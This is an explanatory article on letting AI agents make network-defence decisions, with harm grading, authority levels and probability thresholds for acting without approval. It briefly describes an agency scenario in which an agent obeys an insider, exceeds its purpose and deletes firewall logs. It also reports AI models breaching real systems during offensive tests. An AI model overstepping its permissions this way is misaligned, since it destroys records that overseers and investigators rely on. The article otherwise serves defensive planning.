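# Delegating security decisions to AI: firewall changes, patching and automated shutdown

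## Which security decisions are being handed to AI, and why

When a computer network is attacked, somebody must decide whether to block traffic, disconnect a machine, urgently install a software fix or shut down a service. Any of these steps can interrupt legitimate work as well as the attack. Software has carried out some of them for decades without asking a person first. The newer proposal is to let an AI agent, meaning an AI system that chooses steps and carries them out with software tools, decide which step to take as well.

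### The parts of a network's defence

A firewall is a device or program that passes or blocks network traffic according to a list of rules. One rule might let anyone reach a company's public website, while another blocks everyone outside the finance office from the payroll database. Changing a firewall means changing these rules, and a badly written rule can block customers.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw. Patches can also alter how a program behaves in unexpected ways, so careful IT departments test them first and install them when few people are using the system.

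Containment is any action that stops an intrusion from spreading, such as blocking an address or disabling an account. Isolation is a form of containment that cuts one machine off from the network. The machine keeps running, but whoever was working on it has to stop.

A security operations centre is the team, in-house or hired, that receives alerts from monitoring tools, sorts them and starts the response. Much of the sorting is discarding false positives, which are harmless activity that a tool has marked as an attack. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), an essay by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, describes organisations that switch on every alert their products offer and overwhelm the team with unimportant alerts. The resulting backlog gives a real attacker enough time to carry out an attack.

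### One intrusion, decision by decision

Suppose a ransomware gang, which encrypts an organisation's files and demands payment, has taken control of an employee's laptop. In a common next step described by MalwareTech, the gang copies a hash (a scrambled form) of an IT technician's password, which the laptop may hold in memory when the technician logs on remotely. Many systems accept the hash in place of the password, so the gang can now log on elsewhere as the technician. A monitoring program on the laptop detects the copying and raises an alert.

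In a traditional organisation, people made every decision from there:

1. An analyst decides whether the alert is real or a false positive.
2. The analyst or a shift leader decides whether it is serious enough to declare an incident, which may mean waking people up.
3. Investigators decide how far the gang has got. If they misjudge this, they may wipe and rebuild the laptop while the gang is already working from a second machine.
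4. Someone chooses the containment: isolate the laptop, disable the technician's account, block an address, or some combination. Disabling the account locks out the gang and also any colleague or service that depends on it, and MalwareTech finds that organisations often leave stolen credentials working for that reason.
5. Someone with authority over the affected systems approves the choice. In many organisations the security operations centre cannot order it directly.
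6. IT staff decide what to patch, which passwords to replace and when the laptop may rejoin the network.

According to MalwareTech, the whole sequence can take days, and the ransomware often activates between the second and fifth steps, after the team has declared an incident but before anyone has acted on it.

### Fixed automation, statistical detection and AI agents

Software can take over some of these decisions in quite different ways, and sales material tends not to distinguish between them. MalwareTech accuses companies that call themselves "AI-native" of implying that nobody else automates anything.

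The oldest way to delegate a security decision to software is to write a fixed rule. A firewall, for example, blocks a forbidden connection without anyone being called. A playbook is a fixed sequence of response steps that people write and software runs. If the monitoring program reports password copying on an ordinary laptop, the software isolates the laptop and notifies the analyst on duty. People choose these responses in advance, without the pressure of an incident, and anyone can read the rules to find out what the software will do.

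Statistical detection changes what triggers a response but not the response itself. A model trained on past activity scores each new event, and when the score passes a threshold set by people, the same fixed response follows. If the response is to isolate a laptop, the system will sometimes isolate the wrong one, because nobody can list in advance which events will trigger it. But it can do nothing else, so the organisation can work out beforehand how much harm a mistake would do. Security operations centres have used machine learning for more than a decade.

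An AI agent chooses its response during the attack. Given the alert about the laptop, it might search the logs, conclude that the technician's account is the real problem, disable it, and then rewrite a firewall rule for the whole office. It might respond differently to an identical alert the following night. An agent can deal with an intrusion for which nobody wrote a playbook, but the more permissions it holds, the more kinds of mistakes it can make. So a manager who has to approve a product for "autonomous response" needs to know who or what chooses the action, and whether the choice is made before or during the attack.

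Some defensive uses of AI raise the problem more than others. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, distinguishes between hardening systems, improving detection and investigation, and automating mitigation and response. Hardening and response change live systems, while an AI system that investigates can give bad advice that a person may still catch.

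### The case for speed

The usual argument for delegation starts with breakout time, the security company CrowdStrike's term for the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike observed these intrusions itself and sells products against them, and the average excludes state espionage. The figure is therefore a fair indication of pace but a poor basis for planning on any particular network.

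CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a case in which criminals went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. In the first half of 2026, the company also observed exploitation of vulnerabilities for which someone had published a working demonstration of an attack, and 88% of that exploitation came within 48 hours of the demonstration.

As MalwareTech points out, the 29 minutes have to cover everything from the first alert to containment, not just triage. If the remedy takes 30 minutes, an attacker of average speed escapes even when a system sorts alerts in milliseconds. This weakens the sales pitch for AI analysts, because reading alerts faster does not shorten the wait for approval. Letting software contain the attack without approval saves time, but a playbook can often do that. For example, employees almost never copy password hashes out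 of memory by accident, so a fixed rule could isolate the laptop quickly and predictably. The case for an AI agent therefore has to rest on intrusions that no rule anticipates.

MalwareTech also doubts that AI explains the acceleration. Breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds without AI.

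According to the same essay, people still do most of the work in a ransomware attack between gaining a first foothold and controlling the whole network, and vendors warn that AI will take over that work. Incidents in the summer of 2026 lend some support to that warning. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, in most cases by basic means such as exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), a report for the news site The Record.

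### Why defence is harder to hand over than attack

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet set AI agents loose, even if attackers can. His NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

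The argument, as Martin reports it, rests on two differences between attack and defense. First, an attacker's tool gets a plain sign of success: the exploit works, or the malware "calls home" to its owner. Automated systems do well with that kind of signal because they can keep trying until they get it, but defensive work often has no clear state that counts as success. Second, a failed attack may have no further consequences, while a failed defensive action can disrupt the live system it was meant to protect. Chismon's examples are a patch that takes down the VPN, the encrypted connection staff use to reach the office network, and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. He concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) likewise lists the need for reliability and a heavier bureaucracy among defenders'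 disadvantages.

Software can easily confirm that an isolated laptop has stopped exchanging traffic, but not that the isolation was necessary, because a laptop that would have spread ransomware looks much like a harmless one once both are offline. An agent can therefore learn from its own results whether it carried out an action correctly, but it is much harder for it to learn whether it should have acted.

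Chismon advises starting with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarizing threat intelligence for human analysts, and offers five criteria, including reversibility, for judging other uses. But he thinks the problem of making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is unsolved.

### Whether attacks have risen

The case for delegating security decisions to AI depends largely on how urgent the threat is, since an organisation that faces few fast attacks has little reason to risk causing its own outage. The Record reported that the NCSC had warned of a "patch wave" as AI uncovered long-hidden flaws in quick succession. In September, Martin observed that patches had come at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. The agency's yearly counts are consistent with that. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports 80 nationally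 significant incidents in the year to August 2026, and Sims's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* reports 204 for the year before. The comparison holds only if the agency counted the same way in both years.

By November the observation was out of date. In NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), Chismon and two colleagues reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) attributes the rise to criminals using agent software written for authorised security testing and running it on cheap open models. One such framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a compromise of the European Commission in October. The infrastructure-tracking company Infrawatch found frameworks of this type running on 8,105 hosts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance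 to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, though a host running the software is not necessarily being used in an attack.

The November post makes action more urgent, but it doesn't make AI the obvious remedy. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, their tools were easy to detect, and the NCSC thinks good basic practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. But it expects agentic defence to become the best answer once the programmes mature.

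NCSC's December post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), concerns a test in which AISI set OpenAI's models against Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. The models had to recover an administrator's password hash. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). These results make one of MalwareTech's arguments outdated, because it relied on an earlier AISI test in which Claude Mythos Preview took over an undefended network in only three of ten attempts.

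The test has large gaps, most of which AISI listed itself. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave them an easier start than AISI intended. More important here, the network ran automated endpoint protection but had no security operations centre and no human or AI response. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable operations team. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run also took 15.4 hours. This figure covers a whole attack, unlike breakout time, which covers only the first move, but it would give a human team time to intervene if an alert reached them and they had authority to act.

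Haigh nevertheless wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to be able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

### What is planned and what is running

The UK's Cyber Shield programme is the country's most ambitious public plan of this kind, though it is still mostly at the planning stage. The NCSC set out the design in July 2026, arguing that AI had cut some attack work from weeks to minutes. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses, and "blue" agents would defend in real time. Infosecurity Magazine lists the functions the system would need, including agents that find and mitigate vulnerabilities by themselves, agents that share what they learn across organisations, and automatic nationwide blocking of malicious domains. Nationwide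 blocking could protect many organisations at once, but a wrong entry on the blocklist would cut them all off from a legitimate site just as quickly.

Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* reports that the NCSC would first test the agents with network defenders in government and critical sectors, and that the agents would work within limits set by their owners, government bodies or regulators. By November, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK, Cyber Shield had become a five-year programme in which the NCSC supplies the platform and data and industry builds the tools. The summary also reports that a pilot of a related project, DROMOS, used frontier AI to search government code and found hundreds of potential issues. Searching code is much easier to hand over than containment because it doesn't interrupt live services.

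Practitioners broadly welcomed the plan but had doubts about its delivery. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old infrastructure and patching timelines would keep defence well below machine speed. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked who would deal with the findings of a large vulnerability scanner. Rik Ferguson of Forescout, quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, agreed with the direction because human-speed operations will struggle against automated attackers. But he warned that in hospitals, public services and operational technology (the computers that run physical processes such as pumps and turbines), a wrong defensive action can do as much damage as the attack.

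## Sorting security actions by the harm a mistake would do

Before looking at any product, an organisation that is thinking of letting AI act on its network should list the actions the system could take and grade each by the harm it would do if it were a mistake. A vendor's demonstration usually shows a system acting correctly on a network the vendor has chosen, which doesn't show what a wrong action would do on the organisation's own network.

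### Listing the actions

The list has to start from the permissions the system would hold, because a description of its job leaves too much out. In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In one of its scenarios, an organisation lets an agent write to files almost anywhere so that it can install patches on company devices. An insider then asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and investigators lose a record they may need. A list based on the agent's job of installing patches would have missed its ability to delete logs.

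For each account, access key and tool the system will hold, someone should list every change it permits and every machine it reaches. The agencies warn that agents may chain tools in ways nobody anticipated. No list can cover every sequence, but this one would at least show the most harm any single step could do.

Sasha Slankamenac, an AI architect at Dariel, suggests in IT-Online that an organisation check whether it can say which systems the agent can reach and where the agent has to stop and ask. If the answers are vague, he would settle them before anything goes live.

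Some actions on the list will not need an agent. The agencies advise organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks.

### The NCSC's five criteria

Chismon's September post for the NCSC gives five criteria for judging the risk of automating an action, which Martin lists as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The definitions below are in the author's words, not the NCSC's.

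- Reach is how many systems and people one action affects. Isolating a laptop stops one person working, while a change to the office firewall may affect everyone in the building.
- Impact is how badly the action would hurt the people and systems it reaches. According to Chismon, some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defensive action that does the same.
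- Criticality is how much the organisation depends on the affected system. It differs from impact: an action can destroy a server of old training videos without much consequence, while a slight slowdown in a hospital's patient records may be serious.
- Predictability is how well people can tell beforehand what the action will do. Blocking one domain (a website's registered name) has few possible effects, but a patch to a large program may change behaviour that other programs rely on.
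- Reversibility is how quickly and completely people can undo the action. Staff can reconnect a laptop in minutes, but they cannot recover deleted logs without a copy. Even when they can undo the action itself, some of its consequences may remain, such as sales lost while a website was unreachable.

Letting the worst of the five scores set the grade is safer than averaging them. A patch to a company's remote-access gateway, the device through which staff connect from home, changes only one machine, and the manufacturer has presumably tested it. In an average, those two good scores would hide the fact that everyone working from home depends on that machine. Anyone who wants to lower the grade should have to give a reason.

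The joint guidance lists only potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is not among the NCSC's five factors, and it is better left out of the grade at this stage. If the grade includes how often the system makes mistakes, a vendor's claim of high accuracy can make a dangerous action look moderate. The error rate matters later, in calculating when the system may act without asking.

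### Five levels of authority

With the harm graded, the organisation can give each action an authority level, which fixes how far the system may go alone.

1. Recommend: the system gives advice, and a person carries out any action that follows.
2. Act after approval: the system prepares the action and carries it out once a person agrees.
3. Act unless stopped: the system announces the action, waits for a set time and goes ahead if nobody objects.
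4. Act and report: the system acts at once and then tells people what it did.
5. Never act: the system can neither take the action nor queue it for approval. It passes on its evidence, and people decide under their own procedure.

"Act unless stopped" works only if somebody is watching. If nobody reads the notice, for example at three in the morning, the AI acts as it would under "act and report", but a few minutes later. Under "act after approval", if nobody answers, the AI does nothing and the attacker carries on.

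The agencies want a system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. If the agent graded its own actions, it could misjudge one and take it without the approval it needed.

### Eight actions graded

The table grades eight actions for a company with an office network, a factory and security staff on call at night. The grades are the author's own, not those of the NCSC or any other agency. They cover only the harm a mistaken action would do. Waiting can also do harm, which may justify giving the AI more authority than the grade alone would suggest.

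| Action | Harm of a mistake | Authority level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise threat reports | Low | Recommend | The summary changes no live system, and an analyst can check it against the reports. |
| Block one known malicious domain | Low | Act and report | Staff rarely need such a domain, and the security team can unblock it in minutes. |
| Isolate one laptop | Low to moderate | Act and report | One person stops working until the team reconnects the laptop. |
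| Disable an executive's account | Moderate | Act unless stopped, after a short wait | The team can restore the account quickly, but colleagues and payments may depend on it. |
| Block a whole network range | High | Act after approval | Customers and suppliers may be among thousands of addresses in the range, and nobody can name them all beforehand. |
| Patch a test server | Low | Act and report | A failed patch delays the testers, customers notice nothing, and staff can rebuild the server. |
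| Patch the company's remote-access gateway | High | Act after approval | A failure locks out everyone working remotely, perhaps including the technicians who would repair it. |
| Shut down a production line | Severe | Never act | A sudden stop can spoil material, damage machines or injure people, and restarting may take days. |

The executive's account is the most debatable entry. A thief who controls it might order payments, so waiting for approval is risky, but wrongly disabling it during a negotiation could be expensive. During the day, a short wait gives an assistant or duty manager the chance to object. At night the executive is probably asleep, so disabling the account after an unanswered notice does little harm.

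A company could reasonably let a system recommend stopping the production line. The stricter level, which makes people start from the evidence, reflects Rik Ferguson's warning, quoted in Professional Security, about wrong defensive actions in operational technology. If the system prepares a shutdown that needs only one click, a tired supervisor may approve it without checking. Starting from the evidence forces people to consider what the machines are doing at that moment.

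### Why the name of an action is not enough

A firewall rule that blocks all incoming web traffic to a server on a test network inconveniences a few developers, who complain and get it removed. The same rule in front of a payment system stops every sale until somebody notices. The rule is equally easy to delete in both places, and the software may log both changes under the same name, so a grade has to cover the action, its target and the time together.

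Even for actions the table rates as low, the harm from a mistake depends on the target. A laptop may belong to the person running payroll that afternoon, or it may control a laboratory instrument. A "test server" may feed a live website because a developer connected the two temporarily and forgot to disconnect them.

Grading actions one at a time can also understate the harm they do together. If an agent isolates 300 laptops one after another, each action affects one person, but together they stop work across the office. The organisation also needs to grade the combined effect and cap how many such actions the system may take in a given time.

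The nationwide blocking planned for Cyber Shield would likewise need a stricter grade than the table gives to blocking by one company. A company can correct a wrong entry after an employee complains, but if the same entry were blocked nationwide, a legitimate business could lose most of its customers before anyone traced the cause.

Grades also go out of date. The joint guidance describes a related weakness in which software checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, so an attacker can exploit an approval that no longer fits the circumstances. The software that enforces grades should look up what the target is each time the agent acts, which is possible only if the organisation keeps a current record of what every machine does and who is responsible for it.

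### How much authority to give now

Security specialists disagree about how far up the scale an AI agent should go today. The agencies' joint guidance is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. In its summary of the guidance, republished by New Business, the NCSC accepts that agents can be useful in cyber defence but advises organisations to start small. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC considers an agent unready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

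Slankamenac would instead match the agent's authority to the consequences of each action. The agent could gather evidence or isolate one laptop with little or no approval. It would have less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, have wider effects or change who has access to what, and some actions would be off-limits. He objects to requiring human approval at every step because that brings back the delay automation was supposed to remove.

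In Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs similarly proposes that organisations approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, while a person still approves changes whose effects are broad or uncertain.

Under Slankamenac's scheme, business leaders would decide which processes must not be interrupted and which can tolerate an agent acting at once. For the second group, they would accept that perhaps 1% or 2% of actions will be false positives, which staff then reverse by hand. At that rate, a company whose agent isolates 1,000 laptops a year would wrongly interrupt 10 to 20 people, which most companies could bear. The same rate would be much harder to accept for an action that can lock out the whole remote workforce. Slankamenac offers the figure as an illustration, not a measurement,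 and accepting such a rate is workable only where staff notice the mistakes and can undo them.

The two positions are closer than they look. If isolating one laptop counts as low-risk, the agencies' rule may already permit it. The agencies also recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages, and they suggest that several agents jointly approve moderate-stakes actions, with a person joining them to approve high-stakes ones. That suggestion would be pointless if agents were only ever meant to do low-risk work. The rule is probably best read as a limit for now, accompanied by advice on how to move past it.

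"Non-sensitive" is the harder condition to meet. An agent that isolates laptops needs access to security logs and control over employees' machines. On a strict reading, the rule would treat that as sensitive work even if each isolation does little harm, and would exclude most automated response by agents.

But the guidance is mainly about agents built on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, not fixed playbooks. A company can therefore follow the strictest reading of it and still isolate a laptop within seconds, using a rule that people wrote in advance. It gives up an immediate response to intrusions that no rule anticipates. This loss is small for a company that has not yet automated the obvious cases, but it grows as the playbooks improve, because the remaining intrusions are the ones they cannot handle.

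The NCSC intends to go beyond low-risk uses. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, the agency says the programme will need AI that system owners can authorise to make "safe, reliable, and significant real-time changes". It set out that aim in July, two months after co-signing the low-risk rule. The two positions are consistent if the rule covers present systems and Cyber Shield covers ones that do not yet exist, but somebody still has to show when an agent is ready to move from low-risk tasks to significant changes.

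### Proving that a low-risk action is low-risk

Both sides would let agents take low-risk actions, so both need a way to tell which actions are low-risk. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* notes that the lowest-risk tasks often involve advising a person, with no direct effect on a system. Actions that do change a system are harder to classify, and Chismon wants research into how to prove "deterministically" that their risk is low. That means using a check that gives a definite, repeatable answer, because a model's estimate or a long run without accidents would not be enough.

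Security teams already make some work safe by testing applications for weaknesses before release and by copying monitoring data to a separate platform, where analysts can examine it away from live systems. An agent that changes a live firewall has no such separation, so evidence that its changes are safe has to come from somewhere else.

As one research example, Chismon asks whether AI could analyse an organisation's traffic logs and show conclusively that it knows every route by which clients connect from outside. If so, the organisation could close all other routes without cutting anyone off. This is difficult to prove because logs record only the connections made while logging was on. An auditor who connects once a year might not appear in three months of logs, and a rule based on those logs could then lock the auditor out.

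The other example tries to avoid that limit by examining the software instead of its history. The idea is that AI could take apart a system and its binaries, the compiled files that a computer runs, and show exactly which network calls the system could ever make. A firewall could then block everything else without breaking any of the program's functions, even those nobody had used for years. This would be much stronger evidence than a log, but harder to obtain. Many programs read the addresses they contact from a settings file or another server, so the binary alone may not contain the answer, and an update can change the answer. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science, also rules out any method that answers such questions correctly for every program, though analysts may still be able to answer them for a particular program.

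This gap affects Krell's proposal, which makes "deterministic validation" a condition of approving actions in advance. Chismon says that kind of validation still needs research for many changes to live systems. Searching the logs for legitimate visits may be good enough before blocking a single malicious domain, but when a firewall rule sits in front of a twenty-year-old business application, there may be nobody left who knows what the application connects to.

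In October 2026 the NCSC announced a new AI chapter in its research problem book, a collection of open questions for researchers. The chapter appears to be the "AI for Cyber Defence" agenda that Martin had said in September was forthcoming. Chismon expects answers to these questions to help justify quick containment, and thinks they could also let organisations automate hardening, so that attackers have fewer ways in.

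Until researchers supply those answers, a low grade remains a judgement. An organisation should write down the facts behind each grade, such as "no live service uses this server", along with who checked them and when. If nobody knows what connects to a test server, the organisation should grade a patch to it as though customers connect to it.

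## Calculating when to act without asking a person

The grades in the previous section measure the harm a mistake would do, but not how likely it is. When an alarm goes off, an organisation can combine the harm and likelihood of a mistake with the harm that waiting could cause, and calculate whether the system should ignore the alarm, ask a person or act at once.

### Why most alarms are false

The calculation starts from the base rate, the share of examined events that are attacks. Suppose that 1 event in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events. In a million events, the detector catches 99 of the 100 attacks and also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless events. Its precision, the share of its alarms triggered by real attacks, is therefore about 9% (99 of about 1,099).

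If b is the base rate, t the share of attacks caught and u the share of harmless events wrongly flagged, then:

precision = b·t / (b·t + (1−b)·u)

People who judge a detector by t and u alone commit the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the example of a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and flagged 1 harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. The share of intrusions caught matters much less. A detector that caught only 70% of them and flagged 1 harmless record in 100,000 would still have 58% real alarms.

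A buyer should therefore ask a vendor how many harmless events the product flags on a network like the buyer's own. In the first example, catching all 100 attacks would leave precision at 9%, but flagging a tenth as many harmless events would raise it to 50%.

Further evidence can also raise the probability that an alarm is real. An alarm with a 9% chance of being real has odds of about 1 to 10. If an investigator finds a second, unrelated clue that is 20 times as common in attacks as in harmless activity, the odds rise to about 2 to 1, or 66%.

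In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested combining signals about linked people, machines and accounts on a simulated network modelled on Google's. This found 71% of attacks with no more than ten false alarms a day, while matching single events against known bad patterns found 73% but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. But the simulation assumes near-perfect logging. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's methods found the test attackers within the ten-a-day limit only once.

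### Deriving the rule

Precision is an average over all alarms, but the decision concerns one alarm. It depends on five quantities:

- p is the probability that this alarm is real.
- S is the loss averted by acting at once against a real attack.
- D is the damage of a wrong action.
- f is the share of S lost while waiting for approval.
- k is the share of wrong actions the reviewer catches.

Assume for now that the reviewer approves every right action and that review is free. If ignoring the alarm counts as zero, the expected benefit of the other two choices is:

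- Act at once: p·S − (1−p)·D
- Ask first: p·(1−f)·S − (1−p)·(1−k)·D

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that acting at once beats asking when

p·f·S > (1−p)·k·D

The left side is what the organisation expects to lose by waiting, and the right side is what it expects the reviewer to save. Asking beats ignoring when the second line is above zero, that is, when

p·(1−f)·S > (1−p)·(1−k)·D

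In an invented example, S is £2m, D is £500,000, f is 0.1 and k is 0.8. Acting is better than asking when p/(1−p) is greater than £400,000/£200,000, or 2, so p must be above 67%. Asking is better than ignoring when p/(1−p) is greater than £100,000/£1.8m, so p must be above about 5%. The system should ignore alarms below 5%, ask a person about those between 5% and 67%, and act on those above 67%. It should ask about the detector's average alarm, which has a p of 9%.

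This kind of rule is older than current AI agents. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), used one for LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read incoming email and could do nothing, ask whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting, or open the calendar unasked. He plotted the expected value of each choice as a straight line against the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. The thresholds between choices were the points where a different line became the highest. *CATWAY* (2026) applies a similar rule to robots and settles ties in favour of asking.

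Horvitz also let users set the thresholds directly, and pointed out that any threshold implies a judgment about how bad each outcome would be. Managers who choose a threshold by instinct can check it by working out what judgment it implies. With the f and k above, a manager who wants 90% certainty before the system acts is treating a wrong action as slightly worse than the attack it was meant to stop. That judgment may be right for a factory but is hardly right for a laptop.

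### What a faster attack changes

A faster attack raises f, because more of the loss happens while the reviewer is deciding. The other figures stay the same in this table.

| Share of S lost while waiting (f) | Ignore | Ask | Act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Below 5% | 5% to 67% | Above 67% |
| 0.5 | Below 9% | 9% to 29% | Above 29% |
| 0.8 or more | Below 20% | Never | Above 20% |

When f rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the threshold for acting falls from 67% to about 29%. An organisation should therefore accept more wrong actions against a fast attacker than against a slow one, and this part of the argument from speed is sound.

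But the threshold stops falling at 20%. Asking is worthwhile only while the share of mistakes the reviewer catches (k) is greater than the share of the benefit lost to the delay (f). After that, the choice is between acting and ignoring the alarm, and acting is better only when p is above D/(S+D), which is 20% here. The detector's average alarm, at 9%, does not justify acting however fast the attack is. Speed is a reason to act sooner on fairly good evidence, but an organisation with poor evidence has to improve its detection first.

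The executives quoted in CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* mostly base their argument on f, saying that people respond too slowly to automated attacks. Gonen Fink of Palo Alto Networks more carefully distinguishes known threats, where he would fully automate the response, from new ones, which he would leave to people. His distinction fits the rule, since an alarm that matches a known attack usually has a high p. It fits less well with the case for AI agents, which depends on handling unfamiliar intrusions, where p is lower and harder to estimate.

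The defender can also change f. An attack does less damage if a reviewer answers in two minutes rather than forty, so paying for a night shift may be a cheaper way to deal with fast attacks than accepting more wrong actions.

CRN also quotes Paul Nguyen of the identity-security company Permiso on the fear of being fired for taking down the chief executive's email. An employee who causes an outage is blamed for D, but nobody sees the loss that a correct action prevented. Staff who choose their own threshold will therefore tend to wait longer than the organisation wants. Agreeing the figures beforehand moves that responsibility to the people who set them.

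### When review is not free

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) does a similar calculation that includes a penalty for each question. A correct repair has a penalty of 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and a question has a penalty of 3 for the interruption. With these penalties, the robot should act without asking if its diagnosis has at least a 59% chance of being right. If the penalty for a question is 6 units, the threshold falls to 24%, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

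In security, an hour of an analyst's pay is trivial beside a £2m loss, but analysts have a limited number of hours. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, CrowdStrike researchers Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) put a review at roughly an hour. At that rate, the 1,099 alarms in the first example would fill more than 130 eight-hour shifts. If a million events is one day's traffic, few organisations could ask a person about every alarm between 5% and 67%, even though the rule recommends it. The main drawback of a review is therefore losing whatever else the analyst would have found in that hour.

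Reviewers also reject some correct actions. If they reject one in ten of these, asking loses 19% of S instead of 10%, and the threshold for acting immediately drops from 67% to 51%.

### Whether the system's probabilities can be trusted

The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the alarms given a probability of 70% are real. If only 40% of them are real, a system with a threshold of 67% will act on alarms that should have gone to a person.

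Language models are often overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on general questions. On average, the models gave 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on easy ones. This is a problem for security because organisations would want an agent instead of a playbook for the hard cases.

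Newer models vary a great deal in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models on four-choice questions. The best two were about as well calibrated as a human volunteer, while five did worse than a guesser who always claims 25% confidence, and one of Google's most recent models came last. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) gave several models a chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 97.9% confidence and answered 97.1% correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 97.8% confidence but answered 84.3% correctly. A confidence threshold that suits one model may therefore be unsafe after the vendor swaps in another.

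A badly calibrated model can still rank cases usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved mathematical problems and estimate its chance of solving each. For the 87 valid problems, its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3%. Even so, it solved 23.5% of the problems it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with 7.1% of the rest. Intrusion detection is very different from mathematics, but a security team can correct for poor calibration there too by recording what happened to past alarms at each score and using the observed frequency as p instead of the model's estimate.

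*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) recommends this sort of correction for security alerts. The correction works only where somebody finds out whether the alarm was real. Usually nobody investigates the alarms that the system ignores, so an organisation has to send analysts a random sample of them to learn how many were attacks.

Khanna and colleagues provide the best test on real security data, using Windows alerts that human analysts had labelled. The model's own probability was useless because the reasoning before each verdict had already pushed that probability close to 100%. They therefore trained a second model to predict whether the first was right, and set the cut-off for closing an alert as harmless so that 98% of closures would be correct. On the following week's alerts, 90.8% of closures were correct, so about 9% were wrong instead of the intended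 2%. The cut-off for "malicious" verdicts held up far better, with 98.9% correct against a target of 99%.

How much that second result favors automatic containment depends on the base rate, the share of alerts that are malicious. Khanna and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.6, without special training, on 1,000 of the alerts. Its "malicious" verdicts were right 96.3% of the time, a measure called precision. The published accuracy figures imply that about 61% of those alerts were malicious, far more than in raw network traffic. If the model made errors at the same rates on a stream in which 1 alert in 100 was malicious, only about one in seven of its "malicious" verdicts would be right. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use without the base rate in the test data.

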